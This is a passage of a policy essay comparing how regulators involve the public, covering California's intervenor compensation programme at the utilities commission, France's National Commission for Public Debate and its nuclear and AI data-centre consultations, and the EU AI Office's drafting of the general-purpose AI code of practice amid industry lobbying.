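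Governor Jerry Brown vetoed six reform bills in 2015 because he thought they contradicted one another. He signed a new package in September 2016, the week after the State Auditor criticised the commission for failing to guard against the appearance of improper influence, as Consumer Watchdog reported. TURN sponsored one of the new laws, Senate Bill 215, which limited meetings between utilities and regulators, required more disclosure and raised penalties, according to YubaNet (2016). The law also provided for disqualifying biased commissioners or judges and made the attorney general responsible for taking commissioners to court if they broke the contact rules, according to Everything South City's *Governor Signs Sen. Leno's Public Utilities Commission Reform* (2016). The attorney general's role is the most important change because the commission had been left to police itself in 2014.

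Private contact in rate cases is still legal if the parties follow the rules. Opponents can use the disclosure notices to answer what a utility has said, but only if they can pay someone to read them and write a reply.

### Who can be paid for taking part

California's intervenor compensation programme pays for that work. (An intervenor is a person or group that joins a case as a party.) The commission started it in 1981, and a state law has governed it since 1985. The fullest evaluation, California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), describes three main conditions:

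- The claimant must be a utility customer or represent customers.
- Taking part must cause "significant financial hardship". An individual has to show that they couldn't otherwise afford it. A group can show that each member has too little at stake to justify the cost.
- The claimant must make a "substantial contribution", which means that its facts, legal arguments or recommendations substantially helped the commission reach its decision.

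CPUC can pay an intervenor even if it rejects the group's position, as it did in one case after finding that the group's unusual point of view had enriched the discussion. But effort alone is not enough. In 1998 CPUC refused to make "good faith" sufficient for payment, because the test would then no longer hold anyone to account.

Utilities sometimes dispute whether a group's work qualifies for payment. When the commission dropped a review of a telecoms merger as moot, it still paid TURN and another group for their work. AT&T's affiliates challenged the payments in *New Cingular Wireless PCS LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, arguing that neither group had helped the commission decide anything.

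The utility in the case usually pays the award, then recovers the money from its customers through rates. If a case covers a whole industry, the commission pays from fees that utilities collect from customers across the state. Either way, the utility doesn't choose who gets the money, unlike a drug company that picks which patients to fly to a hearing.

### A claim from start to finish

An intervenor must file a notice of intent, with an estimate of its costs, within 30 days of the prehearing conference. After the final decision, it normally has 60 days to submit a claim with a timesheet covering every hour, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program*. A judge and an analyst check the hours, hourly rates and the intervenor's contribution, then draft an award for the commissioners to vote on. By law, the commission has 75 days to decide.

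One of TURN's claims was for $182,766.25, for its work on a July 2024 decision in a rate case that PG&E had begun in June 2021. A 2023 state law had provided for a new way to handle the cost of connecting homes and businesses to the grid. In the July 2024 decision, the commission set up an account to track PG&E's connection costs above the amount already in its rates. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2025) awarded TURN the full amount on 14 March 2025.

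PG&E later asked to raise the caps on this spending, and TURN argued that the company's forecasts were too high. In August 2025 CPUC assumed slower growth and cut the caps for 2025 and 2026 by more than $1.2 billion in total. When TURN claimed payment for this work too, CPUC compared TURN's account of its contributions with the decision, point by point, and marked the ones it accepted as "Verified".

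Other groups receive a smaller share of what they claim. The Green Power Institute asked for $69,125 for its work on utilities' plans to buy renewable energy. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute* awarded it $15,208, or 22% of the claim.

### What the programme costs and saves

From 2008 to 2012 the commission awarded $25.5 million on 337 claims, or about $5 million a year, and paid less than the full amount on 80% of them. The programme has probably grown since then, because TURN alone received $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024, or roughly $6 million a year. By comparison, two decisions in November 2026 let PG&E begin billing its customers for $2.2 billion.

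The State Auditor cites compensation decisions that estimate how much customers benefited from intervenors' work. In one case, the意 estimated benefit was $354 million and the intervenor received $784,000. In another, the estimated benefit was about $130 million and the intervenor received $586,000. These estimates are rough because a utility that expects cuts may ask for more than it needs, and several parties often argue for the same cut. But even if the true saving in the first case was only 1% of the estimate, it was more than four times what the intervenor received.

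### The state's own advocate

California also has a public body, the Public Advocates Office, that argues for customers in the same cases. It belongs to the commission, but the governor appoints its director and can dismiss them at any time. By law, its goal is to obtain the lowest possible rate consistent with safe and reliable service. In 2012, when it was called the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, it had 137 authorised staff and took part in 176 proceedings. TURN, by comparison, has 12 lawyers and five policy analysts, who work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year.

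Intervenors must explain in their claims how they avoided duplicating the office's work. The office's acting director told the State Auditor that intervenors add expertise and sometimes raise issues the office does not.

Having both kinds of advocate also protects against different kinds of pressure. Unlike TURN, the office doesn't need the commission to approve its bills case by case. But the governor chooses both its director and the commissioners. If a governor sides with the utilities, TURN is better placed to resist, because the governor can't dismiss its lawyers.

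### Late payment

The commission has paid intervenors late for decades. *Internal Government Review of Agencies* (1992) reports that the commission missed its deadline in 32 of 38 decisions, by four months on average. From 2008 to 2012, it met the 75-day limit for only 6% of claims and was more than six months late on 30%. The chief judge explained that claims tend to arrive in batches and that the public may need 30 days to comment on a proposed award. The State Auditor replied that none of the commission's reasons fully accounted for the delays, and that staff had never analysed where they occurred.

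Many claims are still late. On 3 August 2026, CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) listed 136 pending claims worth about $19.8 million, and 114 of them had passed 75 days. The share of all claims that are late is probably lower, because claims that the commission settles quickly soon leave the list. The Green Power Institute was waiting for about $2.2 million on 17 claims, the oldest from January 2023.

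Customers pay interest on late awards, but a small group still has to pay its staff while it waits. Receiving part of the money when it files its claim would help, and the group would repay any amount the commission later disallowed.

### Repeat recipients

Ten groups received 84% of the money from 2008 to 2012, and TURN received about half. TURN got 94% of what it asked for, while groups outside the top ten got 67%. The Environmental Defense Fund, itself a recipient, reviewed such programmes and found that money and procedure remain serious barriers for poorer communities.

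The State Auditor nevertheless found that a broad range of interests took part, including low-income customers, minority groups and environmentalists. The Consumer Federation of California, one of the ten, welcomed the audit in *State Auditor vindicates CPUC Intervenor Compensation Program*. Some concentration is also useful, since a group needs years of practice to challenge a utility's experts. But if TURN overlooks an issue or settles for too little, few others will be ready to object.

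The commission's checks on claimants had gaps too. The former head of one consumer group claimed fees as an attorney more than 23 years after he was last an active member of the state bar. The State Auditor thought the commission might have overpaid him. The commission later completed a study of market rates and introduced new hourly rates from 2021.

### Dependence on the regulator's approval

The commission decides whether its critics get paid, so a group may hesitate to offend it. In 2014 it rejected in full a $224,545 claim from the lawyer Aguirre, who had fought San Diego Gas & Electric's attempt to charge customers for wildfire costs. The San Diego Reader, which is openly hostile to the commission, called this revenge. Clean Coalition (2020) complained that the commission had found it ineligible after years of awards with no questions about its status.

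Neither refusal proves retaliation, and TURN's record is evidence against a general policy of retaliation. TURN sponsored the 2016 law against the commission's private dealings and still received 94% of what it claimed from 2020 to early 2024. But the commission would find it harder to refuse a well-known group with a large legal staff than a newcomer. Intervenors can ask for a rehearing and then go to court, though that could cost more than a small claim is worth. The state could reduce intervenors' dependence on the commission by having someone outside it rule on disputed claims.

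### Decisions for and against customers in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 the commission sided with consumer groups over power cuts to people who fall behind on their bills. TURN had asked it two years earlier to tighten the rule that stopped utilities from cutting off power when forecasts exceeded 100°F. The commission told the utilities to propose something better, found that their plan would change almost nothing, and wrote stronger rules itself after they missed a deadline. It lowered the limit to 90°F and gave them six months to adopt regional standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state* (2026). Paid representatives were especially useful here because the people at risk, who could not pay their electricity bills, could not afford a lawyer either.

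The commission also plans to revise its procedure for general rate cases, partly to increase transparency (DiGangi, 2026, *California PUC to revise general rate case plan around transparency goals*). It last updated the whole procedure in 2007.

Customers' advocates have fared worse in other cases. In November 2026 the commission approved two PG&E rate increases shortly before Xavier Becerra, who had promised to freeze electricity rates, was due to take office as governor. A proposed decision would also spare PG&E most of the damage costs from two wildfires, rejecting consumer advocates' claims that the company had been negligent. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026) quotes Loretta Lynch, a former president of the commission, calling the rush of decisions "more egregious than I've ever seen." A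 commission spokesperson replied that it often has a lot to finish at the end of the year and that it considers rate requests thoroughly and in public.

Two commissioners' terms end in January 2027, so Becerra will be able to change who decides these cases. He will also be able to replace the director of the Public Advocates Office.

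## France's National Commission for Public Debate: a separate body runs the consultation

In France, a public body called the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), or National Commission for Public Debate, consults people on large construction projects, but others make the decisions. California's commission, by contrast, hears utility cases, decides them and approves the bills its critics submit for payment.

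The National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) grew out of a conflict over a high-speed railway to the Mediterranean. In the 1990s people learned about the plan from the press, and residents near the line organised their own debate, which inspired the commission, according to the CNDP (2023). Parliament created the commission in February 1995. Chantal Jouanno, a former president of the CNDP, told the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that resistance delayed its start by two years. She also said the railway conflict had shown that nobody could later make up for a lack of discussion at the beginning.

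### What the CNDP can and cannot do

Since 2002 the CNDP has been an independent authority that acts in the state's name but takes no instructions from the government. It has a president, two vice-presidents and 22 other members, who include judges, elected officials and representatives of civil society. Nobody can remove those 22 during their five-year terms, according to the CNDP (2024). Since 2005 the constitution has given everyone the right to take part in public decisions that affect the environment.

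The law lists the kinds of project that developers must refer to the CNDP, such as nuclear plants and high-speed railways. The CNDP can't take up a project on its own initiative or say whether the project should go ahead. The developer decides whether to continue, and the state decides whether to grant the permits. By the end of 2025 the CNDP had organised 120 public debates and overseen 579 smaller consultations, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

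This protects the CNDP better from developers than from politicians. The government can change the list of projects by decree, and Parliament votes on the CNDP's budget. Its current president, Marc Papinutti, used to run ministers' private offices. At his 2023 appointment hearing, a member of parliament pointed out that the CNDP would probably handle those ministers' projects, and that Papinutti favoured requiring fewer debates, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*.

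### How a public debate works

A full debate has seven steps:

1. The developer refers its project to the CNDP.
2. The CNDP chooses between a public debate, run by a team it appoints, and a lighter consultation. The developer runs the lighter kind itself, while one or more "guarantors" appointed by the CNDP watch over it. Guarantors must have no conflict of interest.
3. The developer writes a dossier on the project, the need for it, its effects and the alternatives, including not building it. The team or the guarantors can ask for anything missing.
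4. If people dispute the developer's facts, the CNDP can ask for independent studies.
5. The team holds meetings and workshops and takes comments online. The developer presents its case and answers questions, but doesn't chair.
6. The team publishes an account of the arguments. It doesn't count votes or recommend a decision.
7. The developer announces whether it will continue, and must explain which suggestions it has accepted or rejected and why. A guarantor then follows the project until construction starts.

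Japan's NISA planned its symposiums with the utilities whose plans its own ministry supported. A French debate team, by contrast, has no project to promote, and it writes the record itself. However, the developer can reject everything the public proposed, as long as it gives reasons in the seventh step.

### Paying without control

A developer can pay for a consultation without controlling it if somebody else decides how to spend the money. French law applies this principle to the guarantors who follow a project after the first consultation. The developer covers their fees, but the CNDP appoints them and sets the terms on which they report to it, so the developer can't replace a guarantor whose report it dislikes. The guarantors' final report is public.

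The protection is weaker when the developer hires the organisers. In the consultation on the Fouju data centres, described below, the company's own consultants ran the events. It would be safer for the developer to pay a fixed sum at the start into an account that only the body running the consultation can draw on. The developer then couldn't withhold the last payment if the meetings went badly for it.

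### The Penly debate of 2022 and 2023

In February 2022 President Macron said in a speech at Belfort that he wanted France to build new nuclear reactors. Days later the state-owned power company EDF and the grid operator RTE referred a programme of six reactors to the CNDP. The first two would be built at Penly, on the Normandy coast.

The debate ran from 27 October 2022 to 27 February 2023. The opening meeting drew 155 people in Dieppe, 45 in Paris and 1,600 connections on YouTube, according to the CNDP's *Compte-rendu intégral* (2022). EDF shared the platform with Sortir du nucléaire, a network that campaigns against nuclear power. In December, 260 people came to a meeting near the site and 220 more joined online.

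The debate's website received 4,551 messages, including 363 questions. The CNDP's *Synthèse de la plateforme participative* (2023) shows that 42% of the messages were about whether France should have nuclear power at all. Another 12% were about this type of reactor and its alternatives, and 10% were about cost. As in the FCC's net neutrality docket, the participants were self-selected.

In *Gouvernance et acceptabilité sociale du nucléaire* (2024), Michel Badré, who chaired the debate team, describes what went wrong. He reports that organisations for and against nuclear power all took part at first, which had never happened before. The government had already introduced a bill to speed up procedures for building reactors. The organisers told participants that the bill did not settle whether to build them, because Parliament would decide that in a later energy law, and participants accepted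 this explanation.

In January 2023 the Senate amended a bill to remove legal limits on nuclear power. The CNDP had protested on 18 January that lifting the limits meant treating the questions and proposals from the debate as irrelevant to energy strategy. The Senate passed the bill anyway on 24 January, according to *La relance du nucléaire ne peut se décider en piétinant la démocratie* (2023), a statement by the energy campaign network CLER. A committee of the National Assembly took up the bill on 1 March, two days after the debate closed. The Assembly confirmed the change before Badré's team published its account on 27 April.

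Anti-nuclear protesters interrupted meetings in Lille and Lyon soon after the Senate vote. The organisers ended both meetings without calling the police, and some supporters of nuclear power accused them of siding with the protesters. On 7 February the CNDP dropped its plans for the last three weeks and used the time to discuss how the public should take part in nuclear decisions.

Badré was defending his own work, although he accepts that the organisers bore some responsibility. He acknowledges that Parliament was entitled to vote as it did. His main complaint is about the timing, and the dates support it. Waiting for the team's account would have delayed the Senate's vote by about three months, and the reactors were not due to start before the mid-2030s.

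### Missing facts at Penly

Neither the government nor EDF gave the public figures for the future cost or price of the electricity. The press revealed in October 2023, eight months after the debate had closed, that the two disagreed over these figures. The organisers' independence did not help much, because they could ask for the figures but had none of their own to offer instead.

Badré's team also struggled to find qualified people who could challenge EDF, because most French nuclear specialists work for a few very large organisations. California pays for such experts in utility cases, but a similar scheme would take years to build up a supply of them in a field this concentrated.

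Small groups worked better than the large public meetings, where presentations by EDF, experts and campaigners left little time for anyone else. Students, groups from social centres, a regional youth council and a panel chosen by lottery each studied the project for longer. Badré thinks their contributions show that people who aren't experts can discuss such technical questions.

The debate ended with about thirty questions unanswered, on matters such as finance, cost overruns and nuclear waste. The team recorded them in its account, and the CNDP's guarantors pursued them in a follow-up consultation that lasted until December 2025. In September 2024 the CNDP published an opinion on the answers it was still waiting for. Debates on the remaining four reactors, at Gravelines and Bugey, finished in 2025, also with questions about cost and finance unanswered. The European Commission has asked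 the French government to clarify these points.

### The nanotechnology debate of 2009 and 2010

An earlier debate, on nanotechnology, went worse. Several ministries had asked the CNDP for a debate on the whole field instead of a single plant, and the organisers planned 17 meetings around the country between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters, among them the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, argued that the state had already committed itself to nanotechnology and that taking part would only help make it acceptable. They drowned out speakers at several meetings. The organisers cut some meetings short and replaced others with sessions the public could follow only online.

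At Penly, opponents joined the debate, and serious disruption began only after the Senate vote. This suggests that people will discuss a technology they reject if they believe the decision is still open. The comparison with the nanotechnology debate is rough, because nuclear power had established organisations on both sides and nanotechnology did not. But in both debates, having independent organisers was not enough to persuade people that the government was still listening.

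### Cuts to the CNDP's remit in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the government consulted on a draft decree that would take industrial plants off the CNDP's list. Under the draft, developers could still hold a consultation under a guarantor, but the CNDP could no longer order a public debate (Les EPL, *Projets industriels vers la suppression de la possibilité d'organiser un débat public*, 2024). In April 2025, as the National Assembly began to examine a bill with the same aim, the CNDP's staff went on strike for the first time in its thirty years (La Croix, 2025). Archimbaud, a former vice-president of the CNDP and so not a neutral observer, estimated in *L'importance du débat public et de la Commission qui l'organise* (2025) that the changes under discussion could remove half of the CNDP's usual cases.

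Some members of parliament wanted to go further. One amendment would have abolished the CNDP to save €3.7 million a year. Another, published by the Assemblée nationale, proposed halving its 2026 budget of €4.2 million because the commission would no longer deal with industrial projects.

In 2021 the CNDP recommended adding data centres to the list, but they were never added. A large data centre could still have come before the CNDP because of its power supply. French law treats a project's grid connection as part of the project, and the list included underground lines of at least 400,000 volts that ran for more than 10 kilometres. In September 2025 the government proposed removing all underground lines from the list.

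It hadn't told the CNDP, which responded by publishing an opinion. *Avis de la Commission nationale du débat public* (2025) argues that the change was probably meant to keep data centres and their power lines out of the CNDP's remit. It also warns that the change could backfire on developers. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2021 that people challenging a project can rely directly on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public participation in environmental decisions. A court could therefore fault a data centre's permit if nobody had consulted the public early enough.

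The government did not mention data centres when it presented the decree, so the CNDP inferred the motive, though the inference is reasonable. The environment ministry's December 2025 summary of public comments still described the exclusion of underground lines. The *Guide sur les dernières régressions* (2026) lists a 2026 decree that changed the criteria for referral. None of this shows that technology companies asked for the cuts.

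### The data-centre campus at Fouju

In May 2025 the French government announced that Fouju, a village of about 650 people south-east of Paris, would host what the developers call the largest AI campus in Europe. The partners are the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and the American chip maker Nvidia. They plan about a dozen data centres, costing €30–50 billion, that would together draw up to 1,400 megawatts, nearly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

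The developers did not have to involve the CNDP, but in July 2025 they asked it to appoint guarantors. The consultation lasted six weeks, from 13 October to 23 November, and the company set its format. The guarantors' report, *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), describes the limits of this arrangement but concludes that it respected the public's rights.

The guarantors interviewed about sixty people, met the project team every week and commented on drafts of the dossier. They also persuaded the company to add a workshop on jobs and a webinar on whether France needs such data centres. Even so, the dossier left out the government's AI strategy and its assessment of how many data centres the country needs.

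Total attendance at the five main meetings was 377, with the most people, 135, at the opening. Some participants complained that the developers talked too much. The guarantors checked the recordings and estimated that the developers and their partners took half of the speaking time at the opening, and members of the public took 28%. At the webinar, five outside speakers took 45% and the audience took 10%.

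The company asked people about the need for the campus, its design, and its effects on jobs, water, noise and farmland. The dossier also covered alternatives to the campus, including smaller data centres spread around the country, a logistics warehouse on the same land, and building nothing. The company said it had examined 55 sites in France, but it presented none of the others for discussion, so residents could not compare them with Fouju.

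The public also had no part in the detailed consultation on the power connection, which the prefect (the state's representative in the area) limited to officials and selected interest groups. Durand and Gillard expected that process to start in early 2026, but *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline by the local authority Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, gives its start date as 30 July 2025, more than two months before the public meetings opened.

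Some participants asked for a national moratorium on large data centres, followed by a citizens' convention and a national debate. The guarantors passed this request to the government. The law requires a developer to reply to the results of a consultation, but a developer can't declare a moratorium, so this request, the broadest one raised, was the least likely to get an answer.

The guarantors credit the consultation with clarifying the use of a training building and adding detail to the environmental studies. They report no change to the campus's size or location. The company altered the site's boundary only because a survey found a protected bird, the corn bunting.

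### Approval in July 2026

The state held a formal public inquiry from 30 April to 30 May 2026, and the prefect approved the campus on 29 July (Lautier, *Nvidia et Mistral veulent un datacenter IA géant en Seine-et-Marne*). In early June, the company had already announced a contract worth more than €120 million for the substation and shared infrastructure (Boursorama, *Eiffage obtient un contrat de 120 millions d'euros*).

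Residents disagree about the project. The mayor expects it to bring in millions of euros a year for a village with an annual budget of €650,000. Opponents have collected 50,000 signatures, though most must have come from outside such a small village. Blot counts six legal challenges in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*.

### Do the debates come too late?

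A 2022 CNDP review of 17 years of nuclear debates found that participants constantly felt the authorities decided without listening to them. Events at Penly and Fouju give that feeling some basis. At Penly, Parliament changed the law during and just after the debate. At Fouju, the local authority's inquiry into rezoning the land first opened in September 2025, a month before the consultation on whether to build. The developers planned to apply for permits in December, although they had until February to reply to the guarantors.

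Supporters of faster procedures often blame public debates for delay. Badré replies that the Penly debate did not lengthen the reactor programme's timetable at all. This is a good defence against the charge, but it is also consistent with the critics' view that the debate made no difference to the decision.

Consulting earlier also has a drawback, because a developer that has not finished its studies can't tell residents how loud the cooling fans will be. People at Fouju asked for many details that did not yet exist. By the time a developer has the details, it has usually spent too much to change its plans easily. The French system partly solves this by consulting twice, first on whether and how to build, and then on the details as they emerge. The first stage still has to come before any commitment, but at Fouju the government had announced the campus at an investment summit seven weeks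 before anyone contacted the CNDP.

The CNDP can't fix the timing itself, because it must wait for a referral and has no power to delay a decision. A law could bar developers from applying for permits or signing construction contracts until the organisers have published their account and the developer has replied. The same people would still make the decision, but the law would have changed little in these two cases. It could not have prevented the dispute at Penly, since a French parliament can always change an ordinary law. At Fouju it would have delayed the permit applications planned for December 2025 by two months at most, until the reply due in February. The company announced its construction contract months after that, and the government had announced the campus before the consultation began.

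## The European AI Office: the code of practice and the Advisory Forum

In France, independent organisers run the debate, but the developer and the state still make the decisions. The European Union gave outsiders a larger role when it needed detailed guidance for AI developers. In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, ran the process and took comments from about 1,000 participants. But the experts were writing for developers who could refuse to sign the code.

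### Why the AI Act needed a code

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act requires the companies that develop these models to document them and respect copyright. It puts extra duties on developers whose models could pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a nuclear weapon or escaping human oversight. The Act gives few details about how to meet these requirements. Companies would normally look to technical standards, but these take years to write. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the code of practice is meant to help companies comply in the meantime.

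There was also a political reason. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported that legislators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 and left important safeguards on fundamental rights and copyright to the code. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and had opposed this outcome. If they are right, the experts had to deal with disputes that the legislature had failed to settle.

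Signing the code gives a company a simple way to show that it is following the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. That can be a lot of work, because the company has to show that its own methods are as effective as the code's. By early August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and Google had promised to, while Meta had not. The AI Office began enforcing the Act a year later.

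### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office opened a public consultation on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions. More than 1,000 people and organisations then asked to take part in the drafting, and the Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The 13 experts led four working groups. They published a draft, took written comments on it, discussed it in working groups and plenary meetings, and revised it.

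We know roughly how many people commented on each draft because a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, requested the Commission's documents and published the correspondence on the website AsktheEU. The Commission held about 354 feedback forms on the first draft, 229 general forms on the second and 158 on the third. It also held 257 forms from one working group on the second and third drafts. Comments may have fallen because the experts had dealt with participants' concerns, or because participants had run out of time or patience.

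Time was short. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The third draft arrived nearly a month late, and participants had until the end of March to comment on it. The Commission published the final code in early July, a few weeks before the duties it explained began to apply.

### Workshops for developers only

The AI Office also invited developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received minutes of these workshops, although the organisers had promised to share them.

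The larger meetings gave everyone else much less chance to speak. Participants typed questions into an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Sources said the office sometimes sidestepped controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said there was no chat function and people could react to speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies but could not get a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

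Campaigners had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. Van der Geest says the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. Other participants did outnumber them, but a place in a small meeting with the people writing the text gives far more influence than a place in a plenary where participants cannot unmute themselves.

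Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said everyone could take part on equal terms and by the same routes (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants could not attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, saying the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission did so while also giving developers direct access.

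Separate technical meetings with developers can be justified, since the experts had to know whether developers could carry out the tests the experts were proposing. But the other participants needed to know what the developers had said so they could respond, as environmental groups did when the EPA was drafting its air pollution rules. Prompt minutes, with trade secrets removed, would have solved much of the problem.

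Getting the records afterwards has been slow. Carvalho requested them in December 2025. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents, although the feedback forms alone numbered almost 1,000. It later sent him several batches of files.

### How the second draft changed

Unequal access seems to have affected the text, most clearly in its treatment of discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, which developers had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU governments, with some identical wording, arguing that addressing this risk should be optional. The third draft made it optional. Developers had to consider the risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

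The copyright rules also became weaker between the two drafts:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | One of several "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from other companies | Carry out "copyright due diligence" | "Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
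| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

In all three cases the text moved in the direction developers wanted. In their papers, developers had also objected to the copyright measures, arguing that these would reverse the burden of proof. The companies were clearly trying to change the code, and the changes came after their objections.

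This still does not show that their lobbying caused the changes. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, so the experts could have moved discrimination for legal reasons, since bias in hiring software, for example, can come from a fairly simple model. Corporate Europe Observatory also chose provisions on which the companies got what they wanted. A fairer test would list all of each group's requests and count how many succeeded, as Yackee and Yackee did for US rules. The feedback forms would make that possible.

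Politicians were also pressing for a lighter code. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the draft, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The US government later objected to the code in a letter to the Commission. The experts may therefore have responded to pressure from the Commission, which had appointed them, as well as from the companies.

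### The need for signatures

A voluntary code gives companies unusual leverage. If the largest developers had refused to sign, many people would have considered the exercise a failure, so the organisers had to give the companies enough to get their signatures. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them. In February 2025, months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign.

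Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, as the final version approached, the Commission met privately with a few leading US companies and gave only them access to the latest text. This is an opinion article, but Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025. If the account is accurate, it is a more serious problem than the workshops, because nobody else could comment on the text the companies were negotiating over.

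Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission had more bargaining power than it realised. It could formally approve the code without the companies' signatures, which would make the code the official way to judge compliance across the EU. Companies that wanted to sell in Europe would have to comply with the Act either way. The signatures that followed partly support this argument, since Google signed while still complaining that the code could slow down AI in Europe. But the text had changed since the second draft, so we can't tell whether Google would have accepted that version.

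Civil society groups could make no comparable threat. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that their presence let the organisers claim public approval. Chatham House views the process more favourably, as a model other governments can learn from, but it wants the AI Office and the experts to publish a report on what went wrong, including which meetings should have been open.

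Developers that signed the code still have a separate channel through the Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission runs. According to the Commission, the taskforce's fourth meeting covered the safety and copyright chapters.

### Consultants with technology clients

The AI Office also needed people to organise all this. It hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had links to companies that the code would cover:

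- Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 while it was working on the code.
- Accenture, which sells AI services and works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. They paid €15,000–30,000 a year, which brought "input on CEPS research priorities".

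The contractors did not write the code, but insiders said they handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the experts. Handling the comments was the most sensitive of these tasks, because an expert with hundreds of submissions to read may rely on a summary that makes an objection look weaker or rarer than it was. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

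Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic standpoint. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone would not explain its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not reply.

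In June 2025 the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They said the Commission had not answered their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Their complaint relied on the Commission's tender, which barred bidders with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance", as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

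The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on this complaint. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing inquiries involving AI, and none of them was about the contractors, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

Two earlier cases suggest what standard might apply. In the first, the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for hiring the investment company BlackRock to study banking rules without properly considering the company's conflicts of interest (Keating, in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*). In the second, the Commission cancelled a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased, according to the European Ombudsman (2023). By the standard of the second case, the Commission should at least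 have kept the contractors away from the summaries.

### Whether the code matches the Act

A code that demands less than the law would be stronger evidence of a problem than a change between drafts, because the law is a fixed standard. A member of the European Parliament thinks the code demands less than the law on energy use. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. The code seems to exempt them in some circumstances, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

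The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain this position (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). If the Commission is right about its powers, nobody has to answer for a mistake in a single provision, because the experts finished their work in July 2025. Even if confirmed, the discrepancy wouldn't show that developers had asked for the exemption.

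### Who writes the technical standards

The standards that the Act relies on in the longer term have a similar problem. The Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The EU's highest court has ruled that such standards form part of EU law.

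CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the public can't see its members' affiliations or its minutes. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, which it describes in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

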